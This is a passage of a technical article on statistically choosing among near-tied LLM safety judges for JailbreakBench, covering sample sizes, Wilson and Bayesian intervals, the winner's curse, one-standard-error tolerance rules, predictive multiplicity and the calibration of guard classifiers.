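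For planning, the gap in the formula should be the smallest one that would change the team's decision. The measured gap between Llama-3-70B and GPT-4, one error in 300, would require about 70,000 items, but few teams would label that many to detect so small a difference. A team can estimate the share of discordant items by counting how often the two graders disagree in a trial run, which needs no labels. Miller gives a paired formula that also allows for several runs per question.

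Relying on standard sample-size calculators can result in a test set that is too small. Kotawala found that three common sources, including the program G*Power, give a sample size for each of two independent groups. A user who multiplies that size by one minus the correlation, to correct for pairing, gets about half the right number. For accuracies of 65 and 60 percent with a correlation of 0.3, this shortcut gives 515 items when the comparison needs 1,028.

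Only items the two graders disagree on affect the accuracy gap, so a team that needs 1,950 items can run both graders on them unlabelled and have experts label just the disagreements, about 195 items. The finance study described earlier took a similar approach.

### Intervals for small samples

The usual 95 percent interval of ±1.96 standard errors is also less reliable on small test sets. Bowyer and colleagues tested this by simulation. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 test sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), 80,000 in all. Because they knew the true accuracy behind each set, they could count how often an interval contained it.

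At 100 items, the usual 95 percent interval missed the true accuracy 7.5 percent of the time instead of 5 percent, and the bootstrap interval also missed too often. The main cause is that the standard error depends on the true accuracy, but the formula uses the measured accuracy. If a grader gets every item right by luck, its measured standard error is zero, so its interval has zero width. The bootstrap has the same problem because resampling results that contain no errors always gives an accuracy of 100 percent.

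Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval keeps every true rate for which the measured rate would be within 1.96 standard errors, calculated at that true rate. With measured rate p and z = 1.96, this gives:

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For Llama-3-70B's 6 misses among 110 harmful items, the centre comes to 7.0 percent and the half-width to 4.4 points.

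The Bayesian interval is based on the assumption that all miss rates from 0 to 1 are equally plausible before testing. After 6 misses and 104 catches, the plausible rates follow a Beta(7, 105) distribution, where each parameter is one more than the corresponding count. The interval is the middle 95 percent of that distribution. Both methods take a line or two of code with SciPy.

| Method | 6 misses in 110 | 0 misses in 30 |
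|---|---:|---:|
| Usual formula | 1.2–9.7% | 0–0% |
| Wilson | 2.5–11.4% | 0–11.4% |
| Bayesian | 2.6–11.4% | 0.1–11.2% |

For a safety classifier, the upper end of the interval matters most because it is the highest plausible miss rate. A classifier that catches all 30 harmful items in a test could still plausibly miss one in nine harmful items overall. The correction is small for overall accuracy on 300 items, where Llama-3-70B's interval moves from 87.4 to 94.0 percent down to 86.8 to 93.5 percent. The simulation included many true accuracies near 0 and 1, where the usual formula performs worst, so the 92.5 percent figure doesn't apply generally to graders tested on 100 items.

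Bowyer and colleagues found similar failures in more complex cases. With paired comparisons on small sets, only their Bayesian methods came close to the intended coverage. With clustered items, intervals based on the clustered standard error also had too little coverage, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters worked at every sample size. They also give a Bayesian interval for F1, because F1 isn't a simple average over items and the usual formula doesn't apply.

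The Bayesian approach also gives the probability that one grader is better. A simple version, which ignores the pairing, draws many values from each grader's Beta distribution and counts how often one grader's value is lower than the other's. For the false negative rates of Llama-3-70B and GPT-4, it gives about an 84 percent chance that Llama-3-70B's true rate is lower. A team choosing between them to catch harm would reasonably lean towards Llama-3-70B, but the evidence is weak.

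### Why the top score is too high

Suppose several graders have the same true accuracy. Each measured accuracy is the true one plus a chance error, and for any grader named in advance the error averages zero over many test sets. The winner isn't named in advance. It wins because its error was the largest, and the largest of several errors is usually positive. This is the winner's curse:

expected top score − true accuracy ≈ c × SE

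The factor c is the average of the largest of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten graders it is 1.54. If all ten are right 90 percent of the time, the standard error on 300 items is 1.73 points, so the top score will average almost 93 percent, about 2.7 points too high.

This assumes that the graders' errors are independent. Real graders often fail on the same items, and only the luck that they don't share adds to the winner's score. If every pair of graders has the same correlation r, the excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r). In terms of discordant items it becomes:

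expected top score − true accuracy ≈ c × √( d / 2n )

| Equally good graders | Independent errors | 10% discordant |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1.0 points | 0.7 points |
| 5 | 2.0 points | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 2.7 points | 2.0 points |
| 20 | 3.2 points | 2.4 points |

Each prompt a team tries on the test set counts as another grader in this table. Twenty versions of a judging prompt for one model will probably have fewer discordant items than twenty different models, so the excess will be smaller, but not zero.

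In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) derive the bias in the top model's score for any pattern of correlation between models. The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of test items, so halving it takes four times as many items. They also measured it on 14 public benchmarks by repeatedly splitting each one in half, choosing the top model on one half and scoring it on the other. The winning score was off by 2.4 points on average.

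The winner's curse is strongest when the candidates are close. In one example, two models have true accuracies of 50 and 50.5 percent on 500 tasks. The winning score is 1.2 points too high on average, and the worse model wins 43.4 percent of the time. When the true gap is 10 points, the better model almost always wins, and the winning score is less than 0.01 points too high on average.

To correct the scores, Xu and colleagues repeatedly redraw the tasks at random and rank the models again. They measure how far each new winner's score exceeds its score on the full set, then scale the average to the full number of tasks. Each redraw uses fewer tasks than the benchmark, about 170 for a set of 300, because otherwise chance gaps between tied models would look too much like real ones. In the split-half test, the correction reduced the average error from 2.4 to 0.7 points. On two benchmarks with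 only 50 tasks each, it lowered the top scores by 3.1 and 3.9 points. It can also overcorrect. In the example with a 10-point gap, it subtracted 0.18 points when almost no correction was needed.

The correction gives a better estimate of accuracy in use, but it doesn't show which grader is best. The two-step rule measures its tolerance from the best score, so if that score is 2 points too high, equally good graders can fall outside the tolerance.

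Scores at the bottom of the ranking are too low for the same reason. Xu and colleagues note that the scores of ten equally accurate models with independent errors spread over about three standard errors, or 5 points on 300 items. When any two of the models differ in correctness on 10 percent of the items, the spread is about 4 points. Ten graders with measured accuracies from 88 to 92 percent may therefore be equally accurate.

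### Which of several equal graders wins

When graders are exactly equal, chance decides the winner, but they don't always have the same chance of winning. *Robust model selection using likelihood as data* (Choi, Spencer and Miller, 2026) shows that when statistical models are equally close to the truth, the choice between them depends on how their scores vary together. (This Miller is a different researcher from the one cited earlier.)

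In their example, the scores of two models vary widely and in opposite directions, while the score of a third hardly varies. Whenever one of the first two scores low by chance, the other scores high and beats the third. The method gives the first two a probability of about 0.48 each of being best, and the third only 0.04, although all three are equally good.

The theory applies to any loss averaged over items, including the error rate. Equally accurate graders have the same variance, unlike these models, but their errors can overlap to different degrees. Suppose two of three equally accurate graders are versions of the same model and nearly always give the same verdict, while the third makes independent errors. The two versions get nearly the same score on any test set, so they compete like a single candidate. The third grader scores highest about half the time, and each version about a quarter.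 A team that compares several versions of one model with a single outside model therefore gives the outside model an advantage that has nothing to do with quality.

Choi and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, the calculated probability that the first of two tied models is better becomes equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, rather than approaching one half. One large test set in five would therefore give one of the two models a probability above 90 percent. If the two judges had the same false negative rate and independent errors, a result as uneven as the 84 percent calculated above would appear about a third of the time. To make ties recognizable, Choi and colleagues propose a score that stays close to 1 for every model tied for best.

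### What remains for the secondary criterion

A 300-item test set often fails to detect accuracy gaps of less than about 5 points, so more graders remain in contention than with a larger set, and the choice depends more on the secondary criterion. In JailbreakBench, for example, Llama Guard 2 remains in contention although it is 3 points behind the leader.

That criterion is noisy too if the team measures it on the same items. Suppose five graders remain, each with a true miss rate of 8 percent on harmful items, and the team picks the one with the lowest false negative rate on 110 harmful items. If their errors are independent, the winner will appear to miss only about 5 percent, because the winner's curse applies again, this time on a smaller sample.

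Measuring calibration takes even more data, because it means comparing scores with outcomes separately in each range of scores. Dividing 300 items evenly into ten ranges leaves 30 in each. If 80 percent of the items in a range are truly unsafe, the measured share has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The usual summary of calibration error is also biased in small samples.

Using the same test items to find the near-tied graders and then to choose among them also links the two results. A grader that by chance misses few harmful items has higher measured accuracy, which helps it qualify as near-tied, and it benefits again if the secondary criterion is the false negative rate. Splitting the data between the two steps removes this link but leaves fewer items for each.

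Some secondary criteria, such as open weights, price and licence terms, don't depend on the test items. Chao and colleagues chose the judge with open weights, and sampling error in a set of 300 items could not have changed which judge had them. On a small test set, these criteria are more dependable tie-breakers than a second statistic computed from the same items.

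## How far below the best still counts as tied

Llama Guard 2 counts as tied with Llama-3-70B if the tolerance is three points, but not if it is one point. The five common ways to set the tolerance are a fixed number of points, one standard error, one standard error of the paired difference, a significance test, and a margin based on the consequences of errors.

A fixed margin in percentage points is the easiest rule to explain, and a team can write it down before anyone has seen a score. But it doesn't account for the size of the test set. A one-point gap on 300 items is a difference of three items, which chance can easily produce, while on 100,000 items it is a difference of 1,000, which is almost certainly real.

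### The one-standard-error rule

The statistician Leo Breiman and colleagues introduced the one-standard-error rule in 1984 for decision trees. Trees of many sizes can have nearly the same error on new data, and the size with the lowest measured error changes from one sample to the next. The rule has three steps:

1. Find the model with the lowest error and calculate the standard error of that figure.
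2. Keep every model whose error is at most one standard error higher.
3. Choose the simplest model that remains.

According to *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022), Breiman's group found that this made the choice of tree less unstable. Statisticians now use the rule for many other models, sometimes with more than one tie-breaker. For example, the econometric method in *Correlated Random Coefficient Distributions in Linear Panel Models* (2026) counts every pair of settings within one standard error of the best as nearly tied. The researchers choose the pair with the most smoothing and break any remaining tie by choosing the smallest model.

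This is the two-step rule with simplicity as the secondary criterion. For JailbreakBench, the standard error of Llama-3-70B's accuracy is 1.7 points, so the cut-off is 89.0 percent. GPT-4 counts as tied at 90.3 percent, but Llama Guard 2, at 87.7 percent, does not.

The rule is popular but has little theory behind it. *Lasso tuning through the flexible-weighted bootstrap* (2019) examined its use with the lasso, a form of regression that drops weak variables. In one simulation, the rule picked models half the size of those with the lowest error. The paper concludes that the rule's only certain property is that it leads to smaller models.

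### Using the paired difference

The original rule ignores the fact that the candidates have seen the same test items. A modified version replaces the leader's standard error with the standard error of the difference between the two candidates. If the leader alone is right on b items and the other candidate alone is right on c items, out of n, the gap measured in paired standard errors is:

Δ = (b − c) / √( b + c − (b − c)²/n )

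A candidate stays in the near-tied set if Δ is at most 1.

Llama Guard 2 and Llama-3-70B differ on at least 9 items and at most 65. Δ is 3.0 if they differ on 9 and 1.1 if they differ on 65, so Llama Guard 2 is outside the tied set whatever the overlap. GPT-4 stays in the set because its Δ can't exceed 0.4.

The original and modified rules will give similar tolerances for most pairs of graders, because Wang found the paired standard error to be close to the ordinary one. The tolerances differ when two candidates make nearly the same mistakes. If two versions of one model differ on only 2 percent of 300 items, the paired standard error is 0.8 points, half the ordinary one, so a one-point gap would exclude the weaker version.

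Fritsch, Walton and colleagues (2025) compared the two rules in *Resonance Statistics -Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation*. They fitted models to simulated neutron measurements, where the true number of resonances, or peaks, was known, and used each rule to choose that number. The original rule chose far too few, a problem that Walton had already noticed grows with the amount of data. The modified rule with a threshold of 1 came close to the true number, especially at lower energies. They chose 1 because it worked best of the several thresholds they tried, and they write that there is nothing fundamentally special about it.

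Manathunga, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *When to Repeat a Biomarker Test?*, tested the modified rule on 200 simulated sets of blood measurements, 50 from each of four statistical models. They then checked how often each selection method picked the model that had generated the data. Choosing the top scorer did so in 161 cases, and choosing the simplest model within one paired standard error of the top did so in 184.

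That is a clear gain, but it depends on breaking ties by simplicity. Picking the top scorer often went wrong by choosing a flexible model that contained the true, simpler one as a special case. When such a model scores only slightly higher, its extra flexibility is probably fitting noise, so simplicity is evidence that a model is right. Open weights or a low price are not evidence of accuracy, so a team that breaks ties by them shouldn't expect a similar gain.

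### Using a significance test

A team can also keep every candidate that is not significantly worse than the leader. Using the exact McNemar test at the 5 percent level, it would probably keep Llama Guard 2, because that model and Llama-3-70B are likely to differ on at least 25 items. If they do, the team would also keep Llama Guard 2 under a one-sided test, which is slightly stricter because it tests only whether the leader is better.

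| Way of setting the tolerance | Tolerance on the 300 items | GPT-4 | Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, one point | 1.0 points | kept | dropped |
| Fixed, three points | 3.0 points | kept | kept |
| One standard error | 1.7 points | kept | dropped |
| One paired standard error | 1.0–2.7 points for Llama Guard 2 | kept | dropped |
| Two-sided 5 percent test | about 4 points if 10 percent are discordant | kept | probably kept |

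The HarmBench judge, 12 points behind the leader, fails all of these.

A nonsignificant difference is weak evidence of a tie. If Llama-3-70B and Llama Guard 2 differ on 31 items, the gap is 1.6 paired standard errors, which is not significant in a two-sided test, so Llama Guard 2 would count as tied. But if every size of gap was equally plausible beforehand, there is about a 95 percent chance that Llama-3-70B is the more accurate judge.

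One standard error is stricter, but it has the opposite fault. It often throws out candidates that are just as good as the leader. With 300 items and about 10 percent of them discordant, the chances are roughly these:

| Tolerance | Drops the lower scorer of two equal graders | Keeps a grader that is truly 3 points worse |
|---|---:|---:|
| One paired standard error | 32% | 26% |
| Two-sided 5 percent test | 5% | 62% |

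A tolerance that reduces one of these mistakes increases the other, and only a larger test set reduces both.

### Why no threshold is privileged

Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, argue that no threshold is correct in principle, just as there is no statistical reason the significance level must be 5 percent. The best choice depends on how likely each mistake is and how serious it is, and both are usually unknown. They use one paired standard error as a convention, without claiming it is optimal.

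They also tested how much the threshold matters. Their problem was to choose between two versions of the causal forest, a method for estimating how much a treatment helps each individual. The cautious version was the default, and they switched to the flexible one only if its error was lower by at least c paired standard errors. They measured regret, which is how much performance a choice loses compared with the better version. On 7,004 partly simulated datasets, where they knew the true effects, the results for c = 1 were:

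| Policy | Average regret | Chose the worse version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Switch at one paired standard error | 0.0124 | 30.7% |
| Always use the flexible version | 0.0136 | 25.2% |
| Always use the cautious version | 0.0344 | 74.8% |

Regret is measured on a scale where 1 is all the predictable variation in treatment effects, so a regret of 0.0124 is a loss of about 1.2 percent of that variation. The rule chose the worse version more often than the "always flexible" policy did, but its mistakes led to less regret.

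Average regret was lowest at c = 0, where the rule picks the version with the lower measured error, and increased as c was raised to 1.6. Above about 1.2, the rule did worse than always using the flexible version. Hou and Fernández-Loría explain that the flexible version was better on most of these datasets, so any rule that favoured the cautious one would lose accuracy. With a different mix of datasets, a higher threshold could have done better.

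Research on near-tied models has not settled on a method either. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, recommend a tolerance wide enough that the set of tied models probably includes the one that will be best in deployment, and suggest estimating the tolerance from confidence intervals. Many other papers show how their results change over a range of tolerances. This is also useful for a team choosing a grader, because if the choice is the same at every tolerance from one to four points, the team doesn't need to decide which of those tolerances is right.

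### A margin based on what errors cost

The standard error measures how uncertain a gap is. It contains no information about whether the gap matters. For that, the team has to compare the cost of extra errors with the value of whatever it would gain by accepting them:

tolerance = value of the other advantage / (number of items × cost of one error)

If a platform classifies a million posts a month and each error costs it an average of 50 cents in reviews and appeals, one point of accuracy is worth $5,000 a month, because it represents 10,000 errors. A rival classifier that would save $10,000 a month in computing is then worth choosing even if it is up to two points less accurate than the best. If the average error costs $5 instead, the tolerance falls to 0.2 points. Missed threats and false alarms rarely cost the same, so the team should do this calculation with the rate of each if it can.

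A grader's errors distort the success rates that a benchmark publishes. On the 300 test items, Llama-3-70B would label 42.0 percent of the responses harmful, Llama Guard 2 41.0 percent and GPT-4 39.7 percent, compared with 36.7 percent in the reference labels. Switching from Llama-3-70B to Llama Guard 2 would change the reported share by only one point, although accuracy would fall by three. Chao and colleagues accepted shifts of up to one to three points from running some models through a hosting service, and by that standard Llama Guard 2 is close enough to count as tied. This result depends on misses and false alarms cancelling out, which they might not do for an attack with a different share of harmful responses.

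A noise-based tolerance shrinks as the test set grows, and a cost-based one doesn't:

| Test items | One standard error at 90.7% accuracy | Cost-based margin in the platform example |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 1.7 points | 2 points |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 2 points |
| 100,000 | 0.1 points | 2 points |

A margin of one paired standard error shrinks as the test set grows. If GPT-4 stayed a third of a percentage point behind Llama-3-70B and the two judges differed on 10 percent of items, GPT-4 would no longer count as tied once the test set passed about 9,000 items, even though it would be no worse than before.

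When Manathunga and colleagues moved from simulations to real records from 20,000 blood donors, their most flexible model beat the runner-up by about five paired standard errors, so a noise-based tolerance would have left only the winner. They still used the runner-up for their main analysis. It left out a slight skew in the distribution of haemoglobin levels, which they judged too small to justify a more complicated model.

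A team can trust a ranking only if the noise is small enough, but whether the ranking is worth acting on depends on the consequences of errors. It makes sense to set the margin based on those consequences first, and then check whether the test set is large enough to show which candidates fall within it. With 31 discordant items, the 90 percent interval for Llama Guard 2's deficit runs from about zero to six points. A team with a two-point margin can't tell whether the deficit falls within it, so the team needs to either get more labels or accept the risk.

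### Equal accuracy, different verdicts

Two equally accurate graders can be wrong about different items. Marx and colleagues say a problem has "predictive multiplicity" when models of nearly equal accuracy give conflicting predictions for the same cases.

Their simplest example has 100 data points in four groups of 25. No straight line can separate the two classes, and the four best linear classifiers each get a different group wrong. All four are therefore 75 percent accurate, but any two disagree on 50 of the 100 points.

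They then measured the effect in eight datasets used to predict whether defendants would be rearrested or miss a court date. For each dataset they found the most accurate linear classifier and searched for all others within a given tolerance of it. They reported two quantities:

- Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction changes under at least one classifier in the near-tied set.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change by switching to a single other classifier in the set.

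With a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4 to 53 percent. In the COMPAS data on rearrest for any crime, ambiguity was 44 percent and discrepancy was 17 percent. In the COMPAS data on violent crime, predictions depended on the choice of classifier for 72.9 percent of African-Americans and 37.2 percent of white people.

These figures describe the worst case, because the search covered every possible linear classifier, including ones that ordinary training would not find. When the researchers trained 1,100 classifiers in a standard way, ambiguity in the first COMPAS dataset was 10 percent and discrepancy was 7 percent. A team with half a dozen graders is closer to this second case. The COMPAS classifier was also wrong about a third of the time, so classifiers of similar accuracy could disagree often. Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy is at most the tolerance plus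 twice the best classifier's error rate. For JailbreakBench with a three-point tolerance, the limit is 21.7 percent, or 65 of the 300 items.

Content moderation has the same problem. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) took the most accurate of eight widely downloaded toxicity classifiers and retrained its base model 40 times, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the starting weights and the order of the training data. They discarded versions whose error rate was too far above the original classifier's, using a tolerance taken from a confidence interval for the original's error rate. This left 35 versions. They did the same with the second-best classifier, retraining it 20 times and keeping 16 versions.

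| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Versions kept | 35 of 40 | 16 of 20 |
| Texts on which at least two versions disagree | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Average disagreement between two versions | 8.3% | 6.9% |

The first measure of disagreement can only grow as researchers add more versions, so the 34 percent partly reflects how many they trained. For a team choosing between two candidates, the 7 or 8 percent is more useful. The texts were also difficult, and the better of the two public models was only 58 to 68 percent accurate on three of the four test sets.

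Versions gave conflicting verdicts even on texts that all human annotators had labelled the same way. Conflicts were also more common for some subjects than others. With the first classifier, about 35 percent of anti-LGBTQ texts received conflicting verdicts, compared with about 30 percent of misogynist or misandrist ones. Gomez and colleagues compare such a classifier to a judge who decides some cases by flipping a coin, because the seed alone determined which of the disputed posts a platform would remove.

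Two models can also give the same verdicts but disagree about risk. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) shows two models that make the same yes-or-no predictions and have nearly equal overall performance, yet one gives a certain case a 9.3 percent risk and the other gives it 40 percent. If a safety team later lowered its threshold to 30 percent, only the second model would flag that case.

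Two graders with nearly equal accuracy are not interchangeable if they give different verdicts on a tenth of items. Before choosing between them, a team should check whether those items are concentrated in one topic or one group of users.

### The argument for choosing in two steps

Multiplicity makes a secondary criterion possible, because equally accurate candidates can differ in ways that matter. The full argument for the two-step rule has four premises:

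1. The gap in accuracy is unreliable or unimportant.
2. The candidates differ in some other property.
3. That property matters in use.
4. The team can measure it well enough to tell the candidates apart.

If all four are true, the team should choose by the other property.

A team that knows a gap is too small to matter loses almost nothing by ignoring it. The case for ignoring a gap is weaker when the gap is only unreliable, because the leader may really be several points better and choosing another candidate is risky. Most small gaps measured on a few hundred items are unreliable in this way, including the one between Llama-3-70B and GPT-4.

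Near-tied candidates usually differ in something, but a second criterion may not separate them. Marx and colleagues tried to break the tie in their COMPAS data by fairness, choosing the classifier with the smallest difference in accuracy between African-Americans and everyone else. They found 102 near-tied classifiers that were also within 1 percent of the best on fairness. A team in this position can use a third criterion or combine the graders. If the graders differ only in their random seed, there may be no meaningful property to choose by.

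Whether a property matters depends on the job. Marx and colleagues support secondary criteria that reflect a genuine goal, but not ones that serve only to remove the conflict. Open weights were a genuine goal for JailbreakBench, but a company that filters only its own traffic may not need them. A team can check whether a property is a genuine goal by asking if it would have named the property before seeing any scores and given up some accuracy for it.

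On small test sets, the metric used to break a tie is often too noisy to separate the judges. The false positive rates of Llama-3-70B and GPT-4, for example, differ by 1.6 points, but each has a standard error of more than two points, so this rate can't reliably rank the two judges either.

### Objections to the rule

The top scorer is still the best guess for which model is most accurate. If Llama-3-70B and GPT-4 differ on 31 items, there is about a 57 percent chance that Llama-3-70B is the more accurate. Hou and Fernández-Loría also found that choosing the option with the lower measured error gave the lowest average regret. But their regret counts only predictive performance, and a team uses the two-step rule because it values something else as well. Choosing GPT-4 over Llama-3-70B would lower expected accuracy by at most a third of a point, so even a modest advantage elsewhere could make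 up for it. For Llama Guard 2 the expected loss is closer to three points, so the advantage would have to be much larger.

A team that passes over the top scorer for a close rival should usually expect to lose somewhat less accuracy than the measured gap. The top score is likely to be partly luck (the winner's curse), so part of any lead is likely to disappear on new data. Raschka (2018) points out in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* that biased scores do no harm in a comparison if the bias affects every model equally, but this bias favours the leader. The team should still take the top scorer if no other property matters or if it can't measure the one that does.

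Another objection is that a cut-off is crude. With a tolerance of three points, Llama Guard 2 is in the set, but with one more error it would have been out, however good its other qualities. A weighted sum has no such jump:

total = accuracy + w × secondary criterion

Choosing w is the hard part. When everything has a price, as in the platform example, w follows from the costs and the sum is the better method. For two candidates, the cost-based margin gives exactly the same answer. But few teams can say how many points of accuracy open weights are worth, and an arbitrary w can justify almost any choice. A large enough w would justify even the choice in the earlier version of JailbreakBench, which gave up 12 points of agreement.

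The jump also matters less if the team repeats the choice with several tolerances. With open weights as the criterion, Llama-3-70B wins at every tolerance below three points. At three points it would probably still win, because it is more accurate than Llama Guard 2, the other open model.

Breaking a tie may not make the chosen model any more accurate. Marx and colleagues make this point about standard statistical tie-breakers, which are meant to improve performance on new data. In their example with four groups of points, no tie-breaker can help, because all four classifiers are equally good. This is a fair objection to presenting a secondary criterion as a way to find the more accurate grader, but it doesn't affect a team that wants the second property for its own sake. Being able to rerun the JailbreakBench judge would still be an advantage even if GPT-4 turned out to be slightly more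 accurate.

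## Calibration as the deciding criterion

Many safety classifiers return a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 means an 80 percent chance that the text is unsafe only if the classifier is calibrated. Classifiers of nearly equal accuracy can differ greatly in calibration, which makes it an obvious secondary criterion.

### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

Accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls. Ranking ability, usually measured by AUROC, depends on the order of the scores. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration depends on the values of the scores. If a team halved both the scores and the threshold, accuracy and AUROC would stay the same, but the scores would no longer work as probabilities. Good ranking is therefore no evidence of good calibration. More generally,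 Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that any strictly increasing change to the scores leaves AUROC unchanged.

Scores can also be perfectly calibrated without adding any information to the verdicts. In the JailbreakBench test, 104 of Llama-3-70B's 126 flags were correct, and 6 of the 174 items it passed were harmful. If a team replaced every flag with a score of 0.825 and every pass with 0.034, the scores would be perfectly calibrated on those 300 items.

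The scores would also be badly wrong on other data, because calibration depends on the data as well as the classifier. If a judge with the same error rates ran on traffic where one item in a hundred is harmful, only 7.6 percent of its flags would be correct, but each would still have a score of 0.825.

Some researchers check the score as a probability of harm, and others check the classifier's confidence in its verdict. A score of 0.1 means a verdict of "safe" with 90 percent confidence. The two checks can disagree. Suppose a classifier is 90 percent confident in every verdict, makes as many flags as passes, and gets 80 percent of its flags and all of its passes right. Its confidence matches its overall accuracy, but its flags are overconfident and its passes underconfident. (Matching the overall spread of human scores is a different property again.)

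### Three measures for the same ten errors

The most common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the items into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the items:

ECE = sum over bins of (items in bin / all items) × | accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin |

The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) need no bins. They score each item separately and take the average:

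Brier = average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one

NLL = average of −log(probability given to the correct label)

Lower is better for all three. Suppose Grader A and Grader B each judge 100 items, half of them harmful, and make the same ten errors: five misses and five false alarms. Grader A is 99 percent confident in every verdict and Grader B is 90 percent confident. Grader A's ECE is its confidence minus its accuracy, 99 − 90 = 9 points, and its Brier score is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.99² = 0.098. Grader C makes the same errors, but it is 97.5 percent confident on 80 items, where it makes two errors, and 60 percent confident on the other 20, where it makes eight.

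| | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| ECE | 9.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Brier score | 0.098 | 0.090 | 0.068 |
| NLL | 0.470 | 0.325 | 0.228 |

ECE gives Graders B and C the same perfect result, although only Grader C's scores help anyone find the errors. The Brier score separates them because it combines calibration with a second quality, called resolution:

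Brier = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration error here is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Resolution is high if accuracy differs widely between high-confidence and low-confidence items. Uncertainty depends only on the overall error rate, and is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for all three graders. Grader A's score is 0.0081 − 0 + 0.09, and Grader C's is 0 − 0.0225 + 0.09.

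The same thing happens with real graders. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) compares ways of deciding which model outputs can go through without review. A language model acting as judge was among the three methods with the lowest ECE, at 7 percent. Its calibration error was low because its scores were close to the base rate. Its resolution was less than half that of a "confidence score head", the alternative with the best separation among those the paper describes.

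### When a calibrated score is useful

Calibration matters when someone acts on the value of a score, whether to block a message or to respond to a monitor's severity rating of a coding agent's action. One such use is setting a threshold from costs. Flagging an item is worthwhile if the expected cost of passing it is higher:

flag if score > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

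If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging an item is 0.05. Each of the three graders passed 50 items at the usual threshold of 0.5, and five of those items were harmful. At the new threshold, Grader A still passes all 50 because it scores them 0.01, and its five misses are as bad as 95 false alarms. Grader B scores its 50 items 0.10 and flags them all, which produces 45 false alarms. Grader C flags only the ten it scored between 0.05 and 0.5. It makes one miss and six false alarms, which together are as bad as 25 false alarms. Grader B does better than A because it is better calibrated, and C does better than B because it has better resolution.

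A team can also set its threshold by counting errors on labelled data, such as by choosing the lowest threshold that flags at most 5 percent of harmless items. Calibration then doesn't matter, because only the order of the scores affects the result.

The same distinction applies to human review. If reviewers have time for a fifth of the items, the team sends them the least confident fifth, and only the order of the confidence scores matters. If the team instead automates every verdict with at least 95 percent confidence, it relies on verdicts scored at 95 percent being right about 95 percent of the time. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models as graders of students' science answers. The models were right about 70 to 78 percent of the time on average, but 86 percent of their confidence scores were above 0.8, so a review threshold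 of 0.8 would have sent few answers to a teacher. The paper recommends setting thresholds relative to the scores a grader produces.

Averaging calibrated scores can also estimate the share of items that are harmful. Counting flags gives the wrong share if false alarms and misses don't cancel out. Llama-3-70B, for example, flagged 42.0 percent of the JailbreakBench items when 36.7 percent were harmful. With calibrated scores of 0.825 for a flag and 0.034 for a pass, the average would be exactly 36.7 percent. On traffic with 1 percent harmful items, however, the same scores would average about 13 percent. The method fails when the harm rate differs much from that of the calibration data, and a team that wants an estimate usually doesn't know the rate in advance.

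JailbreakBench needed only yes-or-no verdicts, so calibration would have been a poor tie-breaker there.

### How well calibrated safety classifiers are

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the calibration of nine open safety classifiers on twelve public datasets. The classifiers don't output probabilities directly, so the researchers took each classifier's internal scores for the two label words, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and rescaled them to add up to 1. They then calculated expected calibration error (ECE) with 15 bins.

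No classifier was well calibrated overall. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, had the lowest average ECE on users' prompts, 14.4 percent, and MD-Judge had the lowest on models' responses, 11.4 percent. Most of the classifiers were overconfident, and the bulk of their predictions had confidence between 90 and 100 percent. ECE also varied widely between datasets, from 4.4 percent on one set of prompts to 33.8 percent on another for WildGuard, so a published ECE is a poor guide to calibration on a team's own data.

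On prompts written to get past safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8 percent and an ECE of 34.9 percent. Liu and colleagues present this as a warning that a very accurate classifier can have unreliable confidence. But overconfidence is a poor explanation for these figures. An F1 of 92.8 percent means that at most 13.4 percent of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence alone can't push ECE above the error rate. If both figures cover the same items, more than half of the 34.9 points must come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied. Lowering all the scores to correct for overconfidence would make this underconfidence worse.

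*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compares general-purpose models with dedicated safety classifiers on the same items. The benchmark takes about 200 items from each of seven public datasets, roughly half harmful and half harmless, and converts every label to "flag" or "do not flag". The datasets cover jailbreaks, toxic dialogue, moral judgements and harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Hu gave six general-purpose models the same instruction and recorded the probability of each chosen answer and the confidence the model stated, from 1 to 10. Four dedicated classifiers judged the same items in their own formats.

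| Model | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | ECE | ECE after recalibration |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4% | 18.6% | 8.7% | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% | 16.9% | 3.7% |
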